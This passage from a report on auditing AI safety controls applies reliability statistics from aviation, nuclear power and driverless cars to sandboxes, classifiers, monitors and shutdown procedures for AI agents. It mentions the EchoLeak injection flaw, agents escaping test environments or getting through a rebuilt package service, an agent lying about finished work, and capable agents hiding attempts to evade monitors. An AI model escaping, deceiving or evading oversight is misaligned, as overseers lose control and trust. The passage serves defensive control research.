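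Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data. They could tell from public information that the software around the model had failed to catch either the harmful input or the harmful output, but not why it failed or whether Microsoft's repair was adequate. The fields in their framework would help with both questions but would not produce a PFD, because nobody would be counting the malicious emails that the assistant's defences blocked.

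A more recent proposal, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), is for researchers who code public reports. It includes a score for controls, with reasons, and lists available evidence separately from evidence still needed. Auditors could also list the two separately, which would make them less likely to code a control as absent just because no report mentions it.

### Cost, confidentiality and liability

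More reporting takes staff time at companies and at the authorities that read the reports. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US agencies, some of them duplicates. A new form for AI controls could add to the confusion. But a developer's software can count demands and agent runs automatically, so reporting those counts should take less staff time than writing accounts of near misses.

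Confidentiality is a stronger objection to sharing logs than to sharing totals. Logs can contain customers' private data and details of a company's models. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep full logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation becomes necessary. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which would be too short for an incident that takes seven months to discover. Totals reveal much less, although a report that a control is degraded could help an attacker. A regulator could keep such a report confidential until the developer repairs the control.

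Liability may be the hardest problem. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would harm both internal audits and public databases. California's case against OpenAI gives other developers a new reason to fear lawsuits.

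Aviation reduced this fear by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator usually cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways copied the model, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

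A protected voluntary channel would still be a good way to learn about near misses. It could not supply a failure rate, however many reports it received, because nobody would know what share of events people had reported. Regulators would therefore have to require reporting of total demands and exposure, even if reports of individual near misses stayed voluntary.

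## Judging controls when serious incidents are rare

An auditor can't calculate a control's failure rate from public databases, and may not be able to from a developer's own records if the developer has had few serious incidents. Such a developer will probably cite its clean record. The auditor then has to judge how strong that evidence is, and find other evidence that doesn't require waiting for a serious incident.

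### How little a clean record proves

A clean record is evidence only if the control faced demands. Suppose the invented developer that tests hacking agents reports a year without an escape. If no agent tried to get out, the year is no evidence about the isolation. If agents tried 20 times, the zero-failure bound on the isolation's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 14%. Even a poor control can produce a short clean record. A control that fails on a tenth of demands has a 35% chance of handling ten demands without a failure.

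Supporting a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 demands without a failure, and supporting one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If a company has ten real emergencies a year, its staff would need a perfect record for 30 years to support the 1% claim and for 300 years to support the 0.1% claim.

### The same limit in aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that complex software met such a requirement, and concluded that nobody could with the methods available. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability, then:

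chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. Similarly, after a control has handled 300 demands successfully, the chance of at least one failure in the next 300 is about 50%.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A developer that patches each successful attack on its classifier can expect a similar slowdown.

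In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long engineers would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy, they would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

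Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A classifier partly fits this description, since each test takes only a moment. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that fast testing adds another source of doubt, because the program that judges the results may be wrong. Suppose an automated grader finds no failures in 3,000 attacks on a classifier. If the grader recognises only half of all failures, the upper bound on the probability of failure on demand is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

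The benchmark for self-driving cars is human driving, which in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

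Driverless fleets have since grown. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. According to ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*, the fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so 275 million miles would take about 16 months. At least for companies that can repeat the same activity millions of times, collecting more data can overcome the limit.

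Waymo's record in one city is closer to the position of most AI developers. Waymo (2026) estimates that typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. ArenaEV reports that Waymo had none. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had none about 30% of the time, so the clean record alone is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. In this case, the count of all injury crashes, including less serious ones, gave much better evidence. It was 86% below the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference.

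### Bayesian estimates and the choice of prior

A Bayesian estimate combines the trial results with a prior, which is a stated belief about the PFD before the trials. One convenient way to state a prior is as a set of imaginary trials. If the prior is worth f failures in m trials, and the control then fails k times in n real trials, the estimate is:

expected PFD = (f + k) / (m + n)

The table applies this to a control that has handled 300 demands without a failure.

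| Prior | Worth | Expected PFD | PFD is below this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion: every PFD from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1 failure in 2 trials | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Sceptical: a similar control failed in 5 of 50 drills | 5 failures in 50 trials | 1.4% | 2.6% |

From the same 300 results, an auditor with no prior opinion could accept that the probability of failure on demand is below 1%, while a sceptical auditor could not. The method at least makes it clear that they disagree because of their prior opinions.

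Its weakness is that a confident prior can determine nearly all of the result. If the company's own engineers start with a prior equivalent to 1 failure in 1,000 trials, their expected PFD after the 300 successes is 0.08%, but 1,000 of the 1,300 trials behind that figure come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini gave a more extreme example in 1993, in which an observer concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test. They accept strong priors only if the observer has scientific grounds for them.

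Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need for a complete prior. The auditor states only a belief that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose the auditor gives a probability θ that the control meets its design target, a PFD of 0.1% or lower, and wants to know whether the PFD is at most 1%. In the worst case, a control that meets the target does so only just, and one that misses it has a PFD just above 1%. After n clean trials:

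confidence = θ × 0.999ⁿ / (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ)

After 300 clean trials, the confidence rises to 94% if θ is 50%, but only to 63% if θ is 10%. The auditor still has to justify θ, because the result is conservative about everything else.

The result also depends on the auditor's prior belief. If the auditor can say only "I am 90% sure that the PFD is below 1%", no number of clean trials will raise the worst-case confidence in that bound above 90%. The least favourable prior puts the PFD either just below or just above 1%, and clean trials are almost equally likely in both cases.

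### Near misses as partial accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has few cases of reactor-core damage to study, so it also analyses events in which only some safeguards failed. Its analysts enter each event's failures into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, resulting in core damage. An event generally qualifies as a "precursor" if that chance was at least one in a million.

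An AI auditor can do a simpler version. For each near miss, the auditor identifies the remaining controls that could have prevented serious harm, and estimates the chance that all of them would have failed. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of accidents.

Suppose the developer had eight near misses last year, and in each one a single remaining control prevented an accident. If that control's probability of failure on demand (PFD) was 0.05, the expected number of accidents was 0.4 (8 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one was 34%. If its PFD was 0.3, the expected number was 2.4 and the chance of at least one was 94%. The developer's record shows eight near misses and no accident in both cases, but in the second case there was only a 6% chance of avoiding an accident.

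The eight events can't show which PFD is right. Even if the same control acted every time, eight successes are compatible with any PFD up to 31%. The auditor should use drills or planted tests to check the remaining control under the conditions in which the others failed. For example, if a tired shift missed the earlier warnings, a PFD measured with a fresh shift is too low.

Unnoticed near misses also make the result too low. If the company's log searches find only half of them, eight known events suggest a total of sixteen, and the result rises from 0.4 to 0.8. An event in which only luck prevented harm needs a high figure, perhaps 0.5, because no control remained. One such event adds more to the result than the eight others combined at a PFD of 0.05 each.

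### Whether near misses predict catastrophes

Safety specialists have argued since 1931 about whether minor incidents can show how well controls prevent serious ones. That year Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would also prevent large ones.

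A case from nuclear power supports taking near misses seriously. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

The Texas City refinery is the counterexample. Its owner, BP, took declining personal injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe, but those rates mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls. They were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, which has different causes and barriers.

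The disagreement is partly about what counts as a near miss. The Davis-Besse event started down the same path as the later accident but stopped before the end, while a worker's fall was never on the path to an explosion. An auditor can use a bow-tie diagram to help separate the two, by checking whether an event got past barriers that also guard against the worst outcome. If an agent gets out of its test environment but finds no working password, the event is a near miss by this test. An agent's lie about finishing a spreadsheet probably doesn't count, although it may be evidence of how the model behaves when a task is hard.

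Waymo's figures fit the more hopeful view, since a reduction in the more common event went with a reduction in the rarer one. Quartz reports that the fleet as a whole had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers did, and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. However, both events are car crashes with similar causes, and Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance.

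Near misses may be less reliable evidence for AI agents than for nuclear valves, because an agent that could plan patiently might avoid any attempt that was likely to fail, and so produce no near misses before a serious attack. METR found in early 2026 that agents were still weak at stealth and strategic judgement, so near misses are fairly informative for now. As agents improve, a fall in near misses could reflect better controls or better concealment. Auditors should therefore check the count against tests in which a capable agent or a human expert tries to defeat the controls without being detected.

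### Combining tests of single controls

If controls fail independently, testing them separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose each of three controls passes 300 trials without a failure, so each has a PFD below about 1%. If all three must fail before harm occurs, and they fail independently, the combined PFD is below one in a million. The company has run 900 trials to reach that bound, and would need about 3 million to reach it by testing the three together.

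The reduction in testing depends on the controls failing independently. If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each control's failures, the combined PFD could be about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent. Separate tests can't detect this because each exercises only one control. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote separate versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the reliability levels aircraft need.

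At more modest levels, an auditor can measure the dependence directly by testing the second control on cases that defeated the first. For example, the auditor could collect 59 different attacks that got past a classifier and run them against the monitor. If the monitor catches all 59, its PFD for attacks of that kind is below 5%. The auditor can multiply this figure by the classifier's PFD because the figure already accounts for the tendency of hard attacks to defeat both controls.

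These measurements can change which control a company should buy. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures have little in common with those of the techniques already in use. Suppose a classifier has a PFD of 1%. Adding a monitor that misses 20% of attacks, independently of the classifier, reduces the combined PFD to 0.2%. A monitor that misses 5% of attacks overall, but half of those that get past the classifier, reduces it only to 0.5%.

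### Structured expert judgement

Some controls cannot be usefully tested in trials. For example, nobody can stage a realistic attempt by a future model to copy itself across several data centres, so an auditor may have to ask experts how likely the controls are to stop one. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, with checks on the experts' calibration and an explicit statement of uncertainty.

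In a typical procedure, experts receive the same evidence and a precise question, such as "On how many of 100 such attempts would staff fail to stop every copy within an hour?" Each expert answers privately, gives reasons and a range, and may revise the answer after reading the others' reasons. The auditor then combines the answers using a rule fixed in advance.

The auditor can use calibration questions to judge which experts' ranges to trust. These are questions with known answers, such as how past drills turned out, and the experts give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer. If only five of an expert's ten ranges contain the answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly about 0.2% of the time. The auditor can then give that expert's estimates less weight.

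Suppose five experts put the PFD of a shutdown at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median is 5% and the average is 9.6%, so using the average instead of the median nearly doubles the estimate. If the shutdown was the last control in the eight near misses, the expected number of accidents would be 0.4 by the median and about 0.8 by the average. The full range, from 0.08 to 2.4, reflects the experts' disagreement better than either figure.

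Experts whose estimates were well calibrated on past drills may not be well calibrated on events that have never happened. They also read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, so five similar answers may provide little more evidence than one. Expert judgement is most useful for deciding which tests to run next, and an auditor should replace it with measurements as soon as they exist.

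### Why evidence about AI controls expires

A valve in a chemical plant may stay the same for ten years, so engineers can combine its test results from different years, but the parts of an AI system change much faster.

Suppose a developer runs 100 realistic drills a year without a failure. After three years, the 300 drills would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 1%. But if a new model arrives every three months and makes the earlier drills irrelevant, the developer never has more than 25 relevant drills, and the upper bound on the PFD never falls below 11%.

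New models can place more demands on a control, as GPT-6 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated test. A more capable agent may also find ways out that earlier agents missed, so both the number of demands and the PFD can rise even if the control doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

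Even a repair can make a control worse, by introducing a fault more serious than the one it fixes. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident that this hasn't happened is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. OpenAI's rebuilt package service is a recent example of a repair that had no such run, because agents got through it within about two days.

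A classifier may have a clean record because no skilled attacker targeted it during the months covered. Attackers also learn, and a newly published attack can make that record worthless even though the classifier has not changed. Reviewing the company's own change log would therefore not reveal the problem.

A developer might argue that its safeguards have always worked on earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case: if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successful releases give a 90% chance of success for the ninth, and only if the ninth model resembles the others.

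### A rule for discounting old trials

An auditor should set the rule for using old data before looking at the new results. The rule suggested below gives old successes less weight the closer the change is to the control.

| What has changed | How to count old clean trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the control depends on | In full |
| The model, its tools or the workload, while the control stays the same | As a quarter each, if 59 fresh trials produce no failure; otherwise as zero |
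| The control itself, through retraining, repair or new settings | As zero |
| A new method of attack has appeared | As zero for any attacker who could use it |

Old failures stay on the record, and the auditor turns each one into a test case. The company gets credit for a repair only after the new version passes that case and a set of similar cases its developers have not seen.

Suppose a pause procedure has passed 300 drills when the company introduces a new model. Staff then run 59 new drills without a failure. The auditor counts the old drills as 75, for a total of 134, which gives a bound of 2.2% on the PFD. The bound would be 0.8% if the old drills counted in full and 5.0% if the auditor discarded them.

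The weight of a quarter is a convention. A weight of one tenth would give a bound of 3.3% and one half would give 1.4%, so the auditor should report how much the conclusion depends on the weight. The weight can't be calculated, because there is no accepted measure of how similar two AI models are. Insurers have a related problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses it for driverless cars that move into new operating conditions.

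An auditor who is unsure which row applies should choose the stricter one. Running 59 unnecessary drills takes a few weeks of staff time, but relying on outdated evidence could leave a broken control in place.

### The case for methods without probabilities

Some engineers would abandon these calculations. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that practitioners they respect strongly oppose using probabilities for design faults, because they think such probabilities can't feasibly be estimated and that people who try are tempted to delude themselves. Gutfraind and Bier take a similar view of probabilities for AI systems.

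They offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields that work without such numbers. Many are design features, such as safety margins and firebreaks. Others are practices for people, such as contingency plans and checkrides, in which an examiner watches an operator at work. A team tried the catalogue on a system that used a language model to answer questions from a knowledge base. It judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31%. The trial dealt with false answers rather than attacks, so it is only modest evidence that the catalogue would improve security.

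Bounding analysis is a strategy that suits audits particularly well. The auditor assumes that a control fails completely and asks how bad the result could be. If the alert-and-stop barrier never acts, the automatic cut-off still ends the run after, say, two hours or one gigabyte of outgoing data. The company can then decide whether it could accept that loss. The auditor doesn't have to estimate the chance that an alert fails, but the limit on the loss does depend on the cut-off working.

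Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities by arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. Engineers who disagree about which practices make a system safer are already disagreeing about how often it will fail. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a benefit of the method if a calculation shows little reason for confidence. They also object to using the difficulty of measurement as a reason to keep certifying systems by good practice alone.

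In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. He adds that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet regardless of those probabilities.

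That combination seems right for AI controls. An auditor can and should measure how often a classifier misses known kinds of attack. For an attack nobody has thought of, a limit on what the agent can reach is more useful than a made-up estimate of the miss rate. Touzet and colleagues caution that firm guarantees about an AI model are hard to obtain because its developers don't fully understand how it works internally, so fixed requirements will mostly have to apply to the systems around it.

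### Safety cases in place of a single failure rate

A safety case divides a main claim about a system's safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. When incidents are rare, this evidence can include drills, inspections, near misses and expert judgement, which don't have to be combined into one number.

For the invented developer, the main claim might be "For the next three months, our hacking tests will not seriously harm an outside organisation." Part of the case could look like this:

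| Supporting claim | Evidence | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| The isolation blocks outside requests | A probe tests it every 5 minutes; experts failed to get out in a two-week attack | Anybody changes the network or the software service, or a more capable agent arrives |
| Staff stop an escaped agent within 10 minutes | 59 unannounced drills without a failure | The monitor, the paging system or the duty team changes, or six months pass |
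| The monitor receives all test traffic | Every run on the computing system's list also appears in the monitor's log | A new type of workload starts |
| An escaped agent has no working credentials | A scan for real keys before each run | The run ends |

The second claim depends on the third. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for doubt about such an assumption by treating the control as failing whenever the assumption is false. Suppose tests give the alert-and-stop barrier a PFD of 0.1% if the monitor receives all traffic, and the auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that it doesn't. The overall PFD could be 2.1% (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02). More drills would barely improve this figure, but a better check of the monitor's coverage could improve it substantially.

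An auditor can also cap the reliability credited to any control. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.0001 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to add a separate safeguard. An AI auditor might require strong evidence, of a kind agreed in advance, before crediting any single control with a PFD below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 2011 that no one limit suits every system, so the cap should depend on the evidence available for each control.

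A safety case can become one-sided because the company writing it wants a favourable conclusion. Touzet and colleagues also warn that safety cases aren't designed to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want developers to build a risk model first and use it to support the safety case. The auditor's job is to look for missing routes, starting with the bow-tie, and to ask what evidence would persuade the company that its main claim was false.

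### The changed audit plan

With plenty of incidents, an auditor could visit once a year, count failures and calculate a rate. When incidents are rare, most of the evidence has to come from events that the company creates on purpose or stops in time, and the auditor has to collect it before it goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring for things that change quickly, reviews after major changes, and periodic deep assessments of slower matters such as governance and safety culture. For the invented developer, the plan might be:

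- **Continuously:** automatic probes test the isolation, and a program compares live settings with approved ones and the list of runs with the monitor's log.
- **Every week:** staff carry out one unannounced drill of the alert and stop, and a proof test of the shutdown on every data centre.
- **Every month:** the auditor reviews all near misses, codes the barriers in each one, and updates the expected number of accidents.
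- **After a change:** a new model, a changed control, a serious incident or a newly published attack triggers fresh tests of every control it could affect.
- **Every year:** the auditor interviews staff, repeats a search of old logs, and has outside experts attack the controls with several weeks to prepare.

If a company runs one drill a week for a year, with no failures and no important changes, the 52 drills would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 5.6%. If the company needs a stronger claim about its staff, it has to run more drills or add an automatic control that it can test thousands of times.

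When serious incidents are rare, near misses are the main data from real operation, so the company must not have a reason to hide them. The auditor can judge the company on how quickly it finds near misses and whether it fixes the problems they reveal, and should investigate if they suddenly stop.

A conclusion with an expiry condition might read: "By 1 March, staff had stopped a simulated escape within ten minutes in all 59 drills, so the PFD is below 5% at 95% confidence for the agents then in use. This finding lapses on 1 September, or earlier if the company changes its monitor, its paging system, its duty team or its most capable agent."

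If a company changes something every month, its findings will soon lapse. It can automate more of the tests, or group its changes so that one round of testing covers several. If it does neither, the auditor should list the control as untested, even if it passed every drill before the last change.
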